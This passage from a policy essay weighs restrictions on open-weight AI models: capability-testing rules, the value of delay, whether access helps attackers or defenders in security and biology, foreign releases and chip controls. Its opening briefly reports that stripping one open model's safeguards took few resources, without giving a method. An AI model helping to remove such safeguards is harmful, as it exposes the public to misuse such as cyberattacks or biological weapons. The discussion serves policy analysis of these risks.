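The position is more moderate than its critics suggested, but a testing rule could have much the same effect as a ban on the most capable open models. Anthropic found in its own tests that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards took few resources. If a test examines what a model can do after someone has removed its safeguards, a very capable open model may fail where an equally capable closed one passes. Anthropic would benefit from that result, though this doesn't make the test wrong.

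### What delay is worth

Both sides accept that restricting open weights would mostly delay access, but they disagree about how long the delay would last and how people could use it. Just Security concedes that export controls "may buy time" but doubts that they can determine who leads in AI when many countries share and adapt models.

A rule that binds only some publishers can delay the release of a dangerous model, but preventing it requires binding all of them. As a rough calculation, suppose three publishers each release a model with some dangerous ability at random times, on average once every six months. The average wait for the first such release is 6 ÷ 3 = 2 months. A rule that binds one publisher lengthens the wait to 3 months, and a rule that binds two lengthens it to 6.

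Each additional publisher a rule covers therefore adds more delay than the one before. Even a six-month delay can be valuable if defenders use it to repair software, as the selected users of Claude Mythos Preview did. Keeping a country's own companies and researchers from publishing is much harder to justify if it adds only one month.

### Who gains more from access

According to the July statement, open models broaden defensive capability. Anthropic answers that the opposite is at least as likely, and that the balance may differ between fields. In software, a defender can use the same model as the attacker to find a flaw, and can sometimes release a fix within days. In biology, Anthropic fears that a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing defences would take years even in the best case.

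Defenders and, reportedly, attackers have used open-weight models. Hugging Face used one to investigate its own breach. The House committees report that several South Korean banks and other financial institutions were breached in late September and early October 2026 and that, according to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Neither case shows what would have happened without the open model, since the attacker might have found another tool and Hugging Face might have found another way to read its logs.

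The difference between security work and biological weapons probably matters more than the general dispute. A publisher or government could accept the risks of an open model that is good at security work, as long as software makers can fix flaws quickly, and still refuse to release one that gives detailed help with biological weapons.

### When other countries keep publishing

The strongest objection to any national rule against publishing weights is that developers in other countries will still publish theirs. On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day the model had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard. An American rule would not have stopped that release, and might have left more users dependent on Chinese models.

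Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". The most obvious candidate is the supply of advanced chips, because few companies can make them and a chip can't be copied like a file. Anthropic argues for chip controls for the same reason. These controls would slow the training of powerful models but wouldn't affect models that already exist.

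China's draft somewhat weakens the objection. The day after Kimi K3 appeared, President Xi Jinping encouraged open-source AI but also called for laws and early-warning systems to keep the technology secure. China has the same problem as the United States, since attackers can use a Chinese open-weight model to attack Chinese banks and power stations. Anthropic thinks this shared interest could allow limited cooperation on testing models, at least for biological weapons risks.

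An agreement between the two countries would not cover publishers elsewhere, and either government might secretly break it. But training a frontier model takes so many chips that few publishers can do it, and those few are much easier to find than the hundreds of thousands of people who download their models.
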